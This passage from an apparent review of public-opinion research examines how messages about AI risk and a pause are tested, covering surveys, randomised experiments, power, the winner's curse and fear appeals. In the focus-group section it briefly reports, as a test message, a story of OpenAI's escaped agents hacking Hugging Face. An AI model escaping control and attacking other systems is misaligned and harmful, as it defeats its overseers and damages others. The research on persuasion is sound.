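The pilot is more useful for comparing the texts with each other, because Wilson assigned people to them at random. He scored the answers from −1 for "less" to 3 for "much more". A story about humans gradually losing control of AI averaged 1.88 for concern, compared with 1.52 for a summary of expert opinion, 1.36 for an analogy in which an eight-year-old has to hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company, and 1.24 for an explanation of how AI could pursue its goals too literally. But even if all four worked equally well, differences this large would occur by chance about 18% of the time.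 People given the story also spent more than four minutes on the survey, compared with about a minute and a half for those given the expert opinions, so the story may have scored higher because it was longer.

Wilson calculated an effect size (Cohen's *f*) of 0.228 for concern and described it as a moderate impact on people's concern. But in this analysis, Cohen's *f* measures how far apart the four texts' averages are, relative to the variation among people who read the same text. It would have been zero if all four texts had raised everyone's concern by the same large amount. Wilson later wrote that he had no plans for a follow-up study and had moved on to running workshops.

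### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed a live audience before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes asking him questions and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both anonymous surveys.

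In the main question, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies developed it "largely unimpeded". They chose among seven ranges, and the median answer moved up by one range, from a midpoint of 50% to a midpoint of 70%. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

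| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Kestin and Soares conclude that such events are most likely to sway newcomers. That is plausible, as experts had presumably heard the arguments before, although the fall among experts consists of two people. But people reported their prior familiarity only after the event, and someone who had just changed their mind might well have decided that they had known very little.

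A split of 29 to 6 is too lopsided to be chance, but a desire to please the speaker, who was in the room and was one of the researchers, could also explain it. Anonymity reduces that pressure but, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, can't remove it. They also found that people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident, and they took this as a sign that beliefs had really changed. This is weak evidence, since an hour on any subject can make people feel better informed, and someone eager to agree could have reported both a higher estimate and more confidence.

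The audience was unusual because its members had chosen to attend an evening talk on why AI might kill everyone. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This self-selection can't create a rise between the two surveys, but other audiences may not show the same rise. The results also exclude the 40 people who answered only the first survey, some of whom may have left because they found the talk unconvincing. Neither survey included a question about a pause, and the results don't show whether the arguments justified a higher estimate.

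### Screening messages

Before-and-after surveys are still useful for discarding bad messages. Demand effects mostly push answers in the direction of the message, so a rise is ambiguous, but a clear fall means something outweighed the pressure to agree. The Fox News result is a reason to test that item again with more people. To identify bad messages, researchers have to record falls as carefully as rises. In its first study, the Observatory classed a lower extinction estimate as "no effect" when judging whether an item had raised awareness, which would hide any item that reassured people.

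Focus groups can help explain why a message fails. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), groups of conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI risk in July and August. Liberals found warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The claim that AI makes people dumber also did poorly, because people who used AI didn't think it was making them dumber. For the second round, Engagious replaced that claim with one about dehumanisation, and the executives' warnings with the story of OpenAI's escaped agents hacking the company Hugging Face. Participants responded better to both replacements.

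Opinion can change between survey rounds even if people never see a test message. The Observatory has continued to ask Americans which events could cause human extinction, without showing them anything first. The share who name AI among their top three rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. Most people in Engagious's groups hadn't heard about the Hugging Face attack beforehand, so news coverage of it probably doesn't explain the better reception in August. The effect of news would be harder to rule out for a campaign that surveys people in spring, advertises all summer and surveys them again in autumn.

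## How a randomised message test works

Unlike a before-and-after survey, a randomised message test includes a group of people who answer the same questions without seeing the message. Researchers assign people to the groups at random. When they compare the groups' answers, anything that affects all the groups alike, such as the week's news or boredom with the questionnaire, cancels out.

### From the text to the result

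Researchers first prepare the messages. To compare a moral argument for a pause with a safety argument, they need texts with the same request, facts, length and speaker.

The meaning of a result depends on what the control group sees. In the experiments described in the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the control group went straight to the questions, so the comparison includes any effect of having read about AI for half a minute. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed tests of election advertisements in which the control group watched an unrelated public service video, for example about smoking. Researchers can also compare a new message with a standard one, which is often a harder test. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, four messages about COVID-19 all made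 people more willing to follow health guidelines than no message did, but none consistently beat a standard public health message across three studies.

Researchers ask participants for their views before showing any messages, because much of the variation in the final answers reflects what people already thought. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of *r*, adjusting for the earlier ones multiplies the number of participants needed by 1 − *r*², so a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves it. McDonald and Hanmer (2025), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, found evidence that people revise their attitudes when given the opportunity in a survey, but the control group gets that opportunity too.

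A computer then assigns each participant to a group at random. The groups will still differ a little by chance, but not systematically, even in traits that nobody measured. In 2018 Swayable, the company that ran the election tests, instead gave the same video to everyone who arrived within a window of one to four minutes. People who arrive together may be alike, so Hewitt and colleagues had to allow for that when they calculated how uncertain the results were.

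Researchers then check that people read and understood the message. The FrameWorks Institute kept each text on screen for at least 30 seconds, and a researcher can also ask what the text argued. But discarding people who fail this check is a mistake. If readers who found a spiritual argument baffling are dropped from the analysis, the remaining readers will be unusually receptive to it, while the control group will still include everybody. An attention check before the message avoids this problem.

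People who quit halfway can distort the comparison in the same way, and so can "don't know" answers. In the 2018 election tests, people who hadn't seen an advertisement were more likely to have no opinion of the candidate, so leaving out people with no opinion could bias the result. A test about a pause would face the same problem, since about a fifth of Americans in Politico's poll didn't know what to answer. One solution is to measure support for a pause as a share of everyone who finishes the survey, including those who answer "don't know".

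Finally, the researchers compare averages:

treatment effect = average outcome among people shown the message − average outcome in the control group

If 53% of the message group and 48% of the control group support a pause, the estimated treatment effect is 5 percentage points. Researchers cannot observe how people in the message group would have answered without the message, so they use the control group's answers to estimate this. The comparison estimates the average effect but does not show the effect on each person. The message may have won over 5% of people and put off nobody, or it may have won over 12% and put off 7%.

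A demand effect can still inflate this estimate, because only the message group reads an argument for a pause. A comparison between two such arguments is less affected, because both give participants much the same hint about what the researchers expect.

### How many people a test needs

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a 5% significance level, which means that a useless message has a 5% chance of appearing to have an effect. For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

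*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the level of support and *d* is the effect to detect, both expressed as proportions. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. When support is near 50%, the formula simplifies to 3.92 / *d*².

| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 |
| 3 points | about 4,360 |
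| 2 points | about 9,800 |

A test needs four times as many people to detect an effect half the size. This makes it much harder to tell which of two messages works better than to tell whether either works at all. Suppose one message raises support by 5 points and another by 3. A test with 1,570 people per group will probably detect the 5-point effect, but detecting the 2-point difference would take about 9,800 per group.

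Even 5 points may be optimistic, since most of the AI-written persuasion in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points. By the same formula, an experiment with groups of 50, the size the Existential Risk Observatory used, could reliably detect only effects of 28 points or more.

### Why the winning message disappoints

Suppose a campaign tests ten messages on 150 people each, and every message raises support by exactly 3 points. In a group of 150, the measured level of support has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 4 points. The highest of the ten measurements will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high, or 6 points. So the top-scoring message will appear to raise support by about 9 points, three times its true effect.

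The campaign picks the message with the highest score, which is usually partly due to luck and so tends to exaggerate the message's effect. This is called the winner's curse. Requiring statistical significance makes the exaggeration worse. If the control group also has 150 people, a message has to gain more than 11 points to pass the 5% threshold, so any of these messages that passed would look almost four times as effective as it is.

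This problem may have affected the COVID-19 studies. An appeal to reciprocity seemed to work, so the researchers tested it again about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions and found no significant effect. They suspected the earlier result was a false positive, but noted that views about the pandemic might also have hardened in the meantime.

One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see any results. The plan specifies the messages, the main outcome, the number of participants, the rules for excluding people and the comparisons. Without a published plan, a researcher can make many comparisons and report only the best. Twenty independent comparisons of useless messages have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result at the 5% level. The *Preregistration* for a test of 20 messages meant to strengthen trust in climate scientists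 is a public example. Preregistration lets readers see how many messages were tested, but it doesn't lower the best message's score.

A second test on new participants corrects the score, because the luck of the first test doesn't carry over. The campaign should use the second result as its estimate, rather than the first or whichever is higher.

If there is no money for a second test, the campaign can shrink each estimate towards the average of all the messages:

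shrunken estimate = average + *k* × (message's estimate − average)

The factor *k* is the share of the variation between estimates that reflects real differences rather than chance. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 points around the average of 3. With 150 people per message, *k* is only about 0.12, so the winning message's estimate falls from 9 points to just under 4. With 1,570 people per message, *k* is about 0.59, and the winner would keep more than half of its lead over the average.

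### Testing a frame rather than a text

Random assignment can show that one article persuades more people than another, but not why. For example, even with thousands of participants, it would not have explained why the Existential Risk Observatory's articles and videos had different results.

Matching texts closely helps, but each text is still only one example of its frame. A moral text may persuade more people than a safety text because it has a better opening line. Suppose the two frames are equally persuasive on average, but the effects of individual texts within each frame have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With one text per frame, the frames will typically appear to differ by about 2 points, and adding participants won't reduce this error. With twelve texts per frame, the error falls to about 0.6 points.

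Blumenau and Lauderdale (2022), in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, tested many arguments about British political issues that used various kinds of rhetoric, including moral appeals, appeals to expertise, metaphors and personal attacks. On average, they found only modest differences between the kinds. A test with one text for each kind could easily have produced a large difference that depended on those particular texts.

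Another solution is a conjoint design, which varies several attributes separately. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical AI regulations. Each regulation prioritised either safety or innovation, relied on either government or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because these attributes varied independently, the 12-point advantage of safety over innovation can't come from safety appearing more often with, say, government control.

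The LSE Impact Blog (2025) describes a conjoint study of climate messages in the United Kingdom. Researchers could use the same method to test messages about AI, randomly combining an argument, a speaker and a request. They could then separate, for example, the effect of a sermon's content from the effect of the bishop who gives it.

However, asking people to choose between two messages measures which one they prefer, and that may not be the one that changes more minds. In the COVID-19 studies, participants rated several messages as more persuasive than a control message, but the later experiments did not find a consistent advantage. A better way to measure persuasion is to show each participant one randomly assembled message and then ask about the policy.

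### Whether testing beats judgement

Testing is worth paying for only if some messages persuade better than others and experienced people can't predict which. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues, then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 laypeople to predict the results. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), the messages came from real campaigns, and 91% of the practitioners had directly helped develop messages.

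Practitioners and laypeople both predicted barely better than chance. Laypeople expected larger effects than the experiment found, and once the researchers adjusted for this, practitioners were not meaningfully more accurate. Neither long experience nor expertise in the issue helped. Errors in the measured effects make any forecaster look worse, but they affected both groups.

In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people forecast the effects of seven messages about masks. Academics and behavioural science practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, but all three groups overestimated the effects. The experts may have done better mainly by overestimating less. If so, their forecasts would help a campaign set its budget but not choose a message.

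The more messages differ in their effects, the more a campaign loses by choosing a weak one. Hewitt and colleagues had access to every eligible test in Swayable's archive from two American election cycles, including the failures, which are rarely published. The archive covered 617 advertisements for Democratic candidates or against Republican ones, in 146 experiments with about 500,000 people.

| Election | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of true effects |
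|---|---|---|
| 2018, mostly congressional and state races | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 2020, races below the presidency | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidential race | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The figure of 1.4 is a correction from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. The standard deviations exclude chance variation and are about half the size of the average effects. An advertisement one standard deviation above average is therefore about 50% more effective than the average one.

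General rules did little to identify the better advertisements. Research assistants coded them for tone, speaker, emotion, use of facts and other features, but several features that predicted a strong effect in 2018 did not in 2020. The only pattern that held across elections was that pushier advertisements did more for the candidate's favourability in both 2020 groups, though not for vote choice. If the same is true of AI messages, a finding that fear works better than hope, for example, may not hold when the news changes.

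Hewitt and colleagues also simulated how many votes testing would add for a typical US Senate campaign, assuming that advertising costs $200 per vote. A campaign with $5 million would buy 25,000 votes without testing, and testing would add about 15,000. A campaign with $1 million would buy 5,000 votes without testing, and testing would add about 1,600. Larger campaigns gain more because they can afford bigger tests and show the winning ad to more people.

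These gains depend on the untested assumption that, outside the survey, differences between advertisements' effects shrink in the same proportion as the average effect. The researchers put effects in the field at roughly a hundredth of those in the surveys. Four of the paper's eight authors had a financial interest in Swayable, which sells such tests, although the company let the academics publish whatever they found. The archive also excludes advertisements about issues. A small group campaigning for a pause has good reason to test before buying a lot of advertising, but less reason to spend a tenth of its budget on testing leaflets.

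### Different messages for different people

A campaign can also use test results to send different messages to different people. In 2022 Ben Tappin and colleagues tested this with video advertisements for an immigration bill and a universal basic income. In the first phase, more than 23,000 people each saw either one advertisement or only basic information about the policy, according to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. The researchers used the results to train a model to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. In the second phase, more than 5,000 new participants either saw the advertisement predicted to work best on them, the best advertisement overall or a random one, or were in the control group.

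Targeting by a single trait, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. Targeting by more traits, up to four, was no more effective than targeting by one. The advantage of targeting varied substantially between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a different campaign situation.

Tailoring has shown less benefit in studies of messages written by AI. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, messages that GPT-4 tailored to the reader were no more persuasive than its best untailored message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* also found no clear advantage for tailoring. The difference may be that Tappin's model used data on how thousands of people had responded to messages, whereas GPT-4 tailored its messages without such data. *The persuasive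 effects of political microtargeting* found a small advantage for advertisements matched to people's personalities, but it measured how persuasive people found the advertisements, not whether their views changed.

Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that campaigners should worry more about finding a message that works for everyone than about personalising it, because advertisements differ in persuasiveness by much more than personalisation adds. For a pause campaign, it would be sensible to find a good general message first and then check whether responses vary with one obvious trait, such as whether spiritual appeals work better on religious people. However, if half the participants are religious, detecting a 3-point difference between the effects on religious and non-religious people takes four times as many participants as detecting a 3-point average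 effect across everyone.

### A test of four appeals

Researchers testing moral, spiritual, aesthetic and safety appeals could use each one to argue for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than today's until an independent regulator finds that people can control them. All participants would answer the same question about this policy, whichever text they had read.

| Part of the test | Specification |
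|---|---|
| Groups | Four appeals; the facts and request without an appeal; an unrelated text |
| Texts | Twelve per appeal, about 150 words each, with the same facts and request and no named speaker |
| Questions beforehand | Support for several technology policies, including the pause |
| Participants | 4,000 per group, 24,000 in total |
| Main outcome | Share of all participants who support the pause |
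| Main comparisons | Moral, spiritual and aesthetic appeals, each against safety |

Researchers can measure how much an appeal adds to plain information by comparing people who read it with a group that reads only the facts and the request. Several writers should contribute texts for each appeal, including people who believe in it, since a secular researcher's idea of a spiritual argument may sound false to a churchgoer. A separate group of readers should then classify the texts without knowing which appeal each was meant to make. Researchers should rewrite any text that these readers misclassify, such as an "aesthetic" text they take for a complaint about jobs, before the test begins.

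If answers before and after correlate at 0.7, and texts within an appeal vary by 1.5 points, this design has 80% power to detect a difference of about 3.3 points between the safety appeal and another appeal, allowing for three comparisons. Recruitment would cost $60,000 at $2.50 per participant, the price Hewitt and colleagues assumed for testing. A result near zero would make a difference of more than about 3 points unlikely.

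Besides support for the pause, the questionnaire should ask about a permanent ban, about limits on image generators, and about whether people would still want the pause if the regulator had already found the systems controllable. These questions help separate people who support the pause for different reasons. The questionnaire should also include factual questions, to check whether a text persuades people by misleading them. Researchers should take participants' religion from records the survey company already holds, because asking about faith just before the text could make the spiritual appeal more effective.

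The preregistration should include all of this, along with the 48 texts. Each text would have only about 330 readers, too few to identify the best one reliably. A second test could compare the leading text for each appeal with a control group, using about 2,200 new participants in each of the five groups, enough to detect a 3-point effect. A campaign should use the results of this second test to choose which text to send.

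## Randomised experiments on arguments, emotions and news framing

No published experiment appears to compare moral, spiritual, aesthetic and safety arguments for a pause. Researchers have varied the reason given for thinking AI is dangerous, the emotion an article is meant to arouse, the news people see and who delivers it. Most collected their data in 2023 or 2024, when people were less familiar with AI, and nearly all measured beliefs about AI or support for regulation rather than support for a pause.

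### Eleven arguments

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, ran four small polls in 2024 and reported them in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* About 570 Americans took part, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again.

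Ten of the arguments were ones that people worried about AI really make. The "second species" argument on AI Impacts' list, for instance, is that humans dominate other animals because we have superior abilities, so AI systems with abilities superior to ours would dominate us. The eleventh was a control, introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to making music.

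At first, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. Those who lowered it often said they found the argument fairly compelling. In the main poll, which left out the counterarguments, 20% of participants raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

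A split of 21 to 7 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the fall was probably real. It is less certain that the counterarguments caused it, because AI Impacts varied them between polls rather than within one. One commenter proposed adding a reply to each counterargument, which would help show whether people were reacting to its content or just to its presence.

The way people entered their answers also affected their estimates. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to put a slider in the same spot twice. People who saw buttons gave much lower initial estimates. Nathan Young, who helped run the polls, suggested that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. The average change of 1.3 points is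 small compared with these differences.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of hand. In one, AI gives some people enough power to impose a future that everyone else would find catastrophic. In another, AI speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies. In a third, events move too fast for anyone to control. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent, including the second species argument, were the next most effective. The argument that nobody understands how AI systems work internally did poorly.

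An appeal to expert opinion did worst, probably because it gave typical expert estimates of the risk as 0.4% to 5%, while the median participant had started at 11%. A typical participant who deferred to the experts would therefore have lowered their estimate. Citing an expert with a much higher estimate might have raised estimates instead.

Participants' ratings of how compelling they found the arguments are hard to use. All eleven arguments averaged between 2 and 3, and the one about music had the third-highest rating, although it was the third-worst at raising estimates. AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell arguments from noise. Participants may instead have correctly judged it a good argument that AI will help make music. In either case, a campaign that chose its message by asking people what they found compelling could have chosen the music argument.

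With about 45 people per argument, chance could easily have changed the ranking, so the broad grouping is more believable than any argument's place within it. The write-up also doesn't mention whether the arguments were allocated at random.

Specialists can also approve of a text without changing their minds. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read material on AI safety and generally liked it, especially an excerpt by Stuart Russell on making AI systems pursue what people want. Afterwards they were slightly more concerned about AI risk, but the change could have been due to chance.

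### A frightening article and a hopeful one

Johanna Roniger asked about a pause in an experiment for her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, conducted not long after the open letter of March 2023. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles she had written. All three explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear article dealt only with the risks. The hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

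The fear article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave the risk the highest possible score, compared with 2% of the control group. It also had the largest effect on support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. She copied the pause question, along with a short summary of the views on each side, from Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hope article's readers were the most supportive, but the differences between the three articles were not significant.

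Her explanation of these comparisons, unlike the comparisons themselves, does not rest on random assignment. She asked participants which emotions they had felt while reading, and found that people who felt more fear were more supportive of a pause, while people who felt more hope were less supportive. She concluded that fear was a major driver of support. But she randomised only the articles, so participants' temperaments could explain both their emotions and their views on a pause. An anxious person who dislikes new technology may feel afraid after reading any of the three articles, and may already have wanted a pause.

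She uses mediation analysis to estimate how much of an article's effect runs through the emotion. The estimate is right only if the researcher has measured and adjusted for anything else that makes people both more afraid and more supportive of a pause. Anxiety about technology could easily be such a factor.

The same problem affects her finding that people who believed regulation would be effective were more likely to support it. The belief may well lead to support, but people who already want a regulator also have a reason to say it would work.

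Roniger wrote that she had tested too many things without robust hypotheses, and acknowledged that the articles differed in more than emotion. For example, readers found the fear article less credible, so its effect reflects both greater fear and lower trust. With about 300 people per group, she could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 standard deviations or more.

### When fear persuades

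Health researchers have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly about smoking, disease and injury. Kim Witte's influential extended parallel process model (1992) divides the response to such a message into two judgements. People first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems serious, they judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response would work and whether they can carry it out. According to the model, people who think they can deal with the danger will try to, while those who don't will manage their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, dismissing the warning or resenting whoever gave it.

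*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) fits this theory. It found that strong fear appeals with high-efficacy messages produced the most behaviour change, while those with low-efficacy messages produced the most defensiveness. An encyclopaedia entry, *Appeals* (2022), goes further and concludes that fear appeals work only when people think they can respond effectively.

Other researchers dispute that fear appeals work only when they offer a remedy. A large meta-analysis from 2015 found that fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The effects were larger when a message included a statement about efficacy, but the meta-analysis found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. If that is right, a frightening message about AI without a remedy would be less persuasive than one with a remedy, but it wouldn't drive people away.

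Efficacy means something different for a pause than for smoking, because smokers can quit by themselves but nobody can pause AI alone. People would have to believe that a pause would make people safer, and that an ordinary person could help bring one about. The objection that other countries would carry on weakens the belief that a pause would work, while cynicism about Congress weakens people's belief that they could help achieve it.

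*Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) distinguishes messages that leave efficacy out from messages that cast doubt on it. Many warnings about AI cast doubt on one remedy while supporting another. For example, "Nobody knows how to control these systems" casts doubt on technical safeguards but is also an argument for stopping. This might be why Roniger's fear article did best on the pause. Her hope article described efforts to reduce the risk, which could make a regulator look useful and a pause unnecessary. The AI Policy Institute's poll is consistent with this, since far fewer voters chose a pause when the alternative was standards that promised working guardrails.

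That explanation remains a guess, because her articles changed the threat and the remedy together. To test it, a researcher would write four articles about a pause, covering every combination of a frightening or neutral account of AI with or without a passage on how a pause could work, and calculate:

interaction = (effect of fear when the passage is present) − (effect of fear when it is absent)

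A positive result would mean the passage makes fear more persuasive, as the theory predicts. A result near zero would mean the effects of fear and the passage add together, so a campaign could use either alone.

### A story about one victim

An article can also arouse emotion by describing a single person. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis, with 1,794 participants from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The researchers used ChatGPT to draft short stories about harms such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes and AI-designed chemical weapons, then edited them. Each harm had one version about an individual victim and another that gave statistics on its scale.

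Every kind of story increased concern, and the stories about a victim increased it significantly more. Ward's team used stories about several harms, so the result is less likely to depend on one well-written story. The researchers attribute the larger effect to vividness, as participants rated the victim stories as more vivid, but this explanation again rests on a mediation analysis. They didn't ask participants about any policy.

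The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was the only one set in a hypothetical future, and the others came from news reports. A story about a catastrophe that hasn't happened can therefore be vivid, although readers may learn little from it about how likely the catastrophe is.

### Headlines about extinction

Critics of existential-risk arguments often say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments on this claim, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, except for a control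 group, which saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The increase on a ten-point scale in the third study was 0.31 points, which was statistically significant before correcting for the number of hypotheses tested (*p* = 0.04) but not after (*p* = 0.25). Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies.

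The studies found no consistent sign that reading about extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was statistically borderline after correction. In the larger third study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants remained more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe whichever headlines they had read. A campaign can probably talk about extinction without making people care less about immediate harms such as deepfakes.

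The rise in perceived capability is harder to interpret. Respondents judged how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first study that this wording might mix up two judgements, since someone can agree that AI could cause a catastrophe while doubting that it will.

### Articles about benefits and risks

Longer texts can have larger effects. In a May 2024 experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, researchers gave about 3,000 Americans a one-sentence definition of AI. Some also read a 426-word mock news article, "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", on improvements to health care, work, public safety and education. Others read a negative article of similar length on the same topics, which warned, for example, that students might never learn to write. The control group read only the definition.

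All answers were on seven-point scales. The negative article lowered expectations about AI's effects on areas such as jobs and health care by 0.80 points, and the positive article raised them by 0.40. The negative article reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points, while the positive one increased it by 0.24. The negative article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the positive article had no significant effect on it.

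The researchers also asked whether scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before more AI applications are released. The negative article raised agreement by 0.31 points. This requirement is close to a conditional pause, although it concerns releasing applications rather than developing more powerful systems.

There are two reasons to treat the larger effects with caution. The paper gives identical figures, 0.24 and −0.67, for support for AI development and for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. More seriously, the survey ended for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that could not apply to the control group. The final sample had 1,330 people in the control group and 829 and 877 in the article groups. If the groups began at the same size, over a third of the readers were lost from the sample,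 enough to bias the comparison with the control group.

Each article also combined many arguments, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the passage on jobs from that of the passage on surveillance. The researchers combined them to imitate real news, and expected larger effects than in earlier tests of single sentences. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, from 2021, support for developing AI was 58% among people who saw no argument, 55% among those who read that AI brings dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", and 59% among those who read that it could solve many of the world's problems. Adding images made no detectable difference.

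### Scientists and journalists

The Existential Risk Observatory could not separate the effect of a news item's source from that of its content. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) varied the two independently. Its 2,142 American participants read a positive text about AI's effect on the environment, a negative one or nothing. Half the texts of each kind came from a scientist and half from a journalist reporting scientists' findings.

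The texts had large effects on people's beliefs about how AI will affect the environment. On a scale from −100 (negatively) to 100 (positively), the control group averaged 8.5. The positive texts raised the average by 20.5 points and the negative texts lowered it by 29.4. The negative texts also made people 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, although they covered only energy use and emissions.

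Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less. The negative texts increased it by 5.4 points on a scale of the same length. Brodeur and colleagues had preregistered one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction, and the increase was significant in that test (*p* = 0.027). It would narrowly miss the 5% threshold in an ordinary two-sided test. They state in their abstract that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the 4.2-point drop missed the threshold even in a one-sided test.

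The positive texts had a much larger effect on support for government subsidies, raising it by 15.4 points for AI-controlled heating and cooling. Tone alone can't explain this, because the positive text was about energy savings in buildings, which the subsidy would pay for, whereas the negative text was about AI in general.

Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the text made almost no difference. The only significant difference, among more than a dozen outcomes, was that positive texts from scientists raised interest in AI-enabled fridges more than those from journalists. Chance alone would produce about one such result in that many comparisons. Brodeur and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on household heating, in which the content of a message mattered but who delivered it did not.

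This is good evidence that a campaign needn't worry much about whether to quote a researcher directly or through a reporter. It doesn't show that messengers never matter, because the journalist was passing on scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific authority, and neither speaker had an obvious political side or a financial interest in AI. The conservatives in Engagious's groups, who were unmoved by warnings from the heads of AI companies, were reacting to a very different kind of messenger.

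### How large the effects are

Dividing each effect by the length of its scale allows a rough comparison. For example, a change of 0.21 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is 3.5% of the 6 points between its ends.

| Study | What people read | What they were asked | Change, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | One argument for AI risk | Probability of extinction or disempowerment | +1% |
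| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines on existential risk | AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | +6% to +7% |
| *Science Communication* experiment | Article on AI's risks | Support for developing AI | −11% |
| *Science Communication* experiment | Article on AI's risks | Importance of federal regulation | +3.5% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Negative environmental text | AI's effect on the environment | −15% |
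| Brodeur and colleagues | Negative environmental text | Support for regulating AI companies | +3% |

AI Impacts' figure is a before-and-after change, while the others are differences from a control group. A change of 3% of the scale could come from many people moving slightly, so it doesn't necessarily mean that 3% of people changed sides.

The biggest changes mostly came when the question closely matched what the text said. Someone who has just read that AI uses as much energy as whole nations can say that AI harms the environment without further reasoning, but to support regulating AI companies, they also have to think that the government should act and that regulation would help. Demand effects are also likely to be largest on questions that closely match the text, because the expected answer is most obvious. These experiments typically changed support for regulation by about 3% of the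 scale, similar to the usual effect of AI-written arguments on political attitudes.

Newer experiments have mostly been about other parts of the AI debate. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue, with a focus on its economic effects. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (2026), telling parents that children's unrestricted use of AI tools could erode their quantitative skills shifted parents' beliefs by 0.43 standard deviations. This had virtually no effect on parents' demand for the tools, but it increased their support for restrictions that would apply to everyone.

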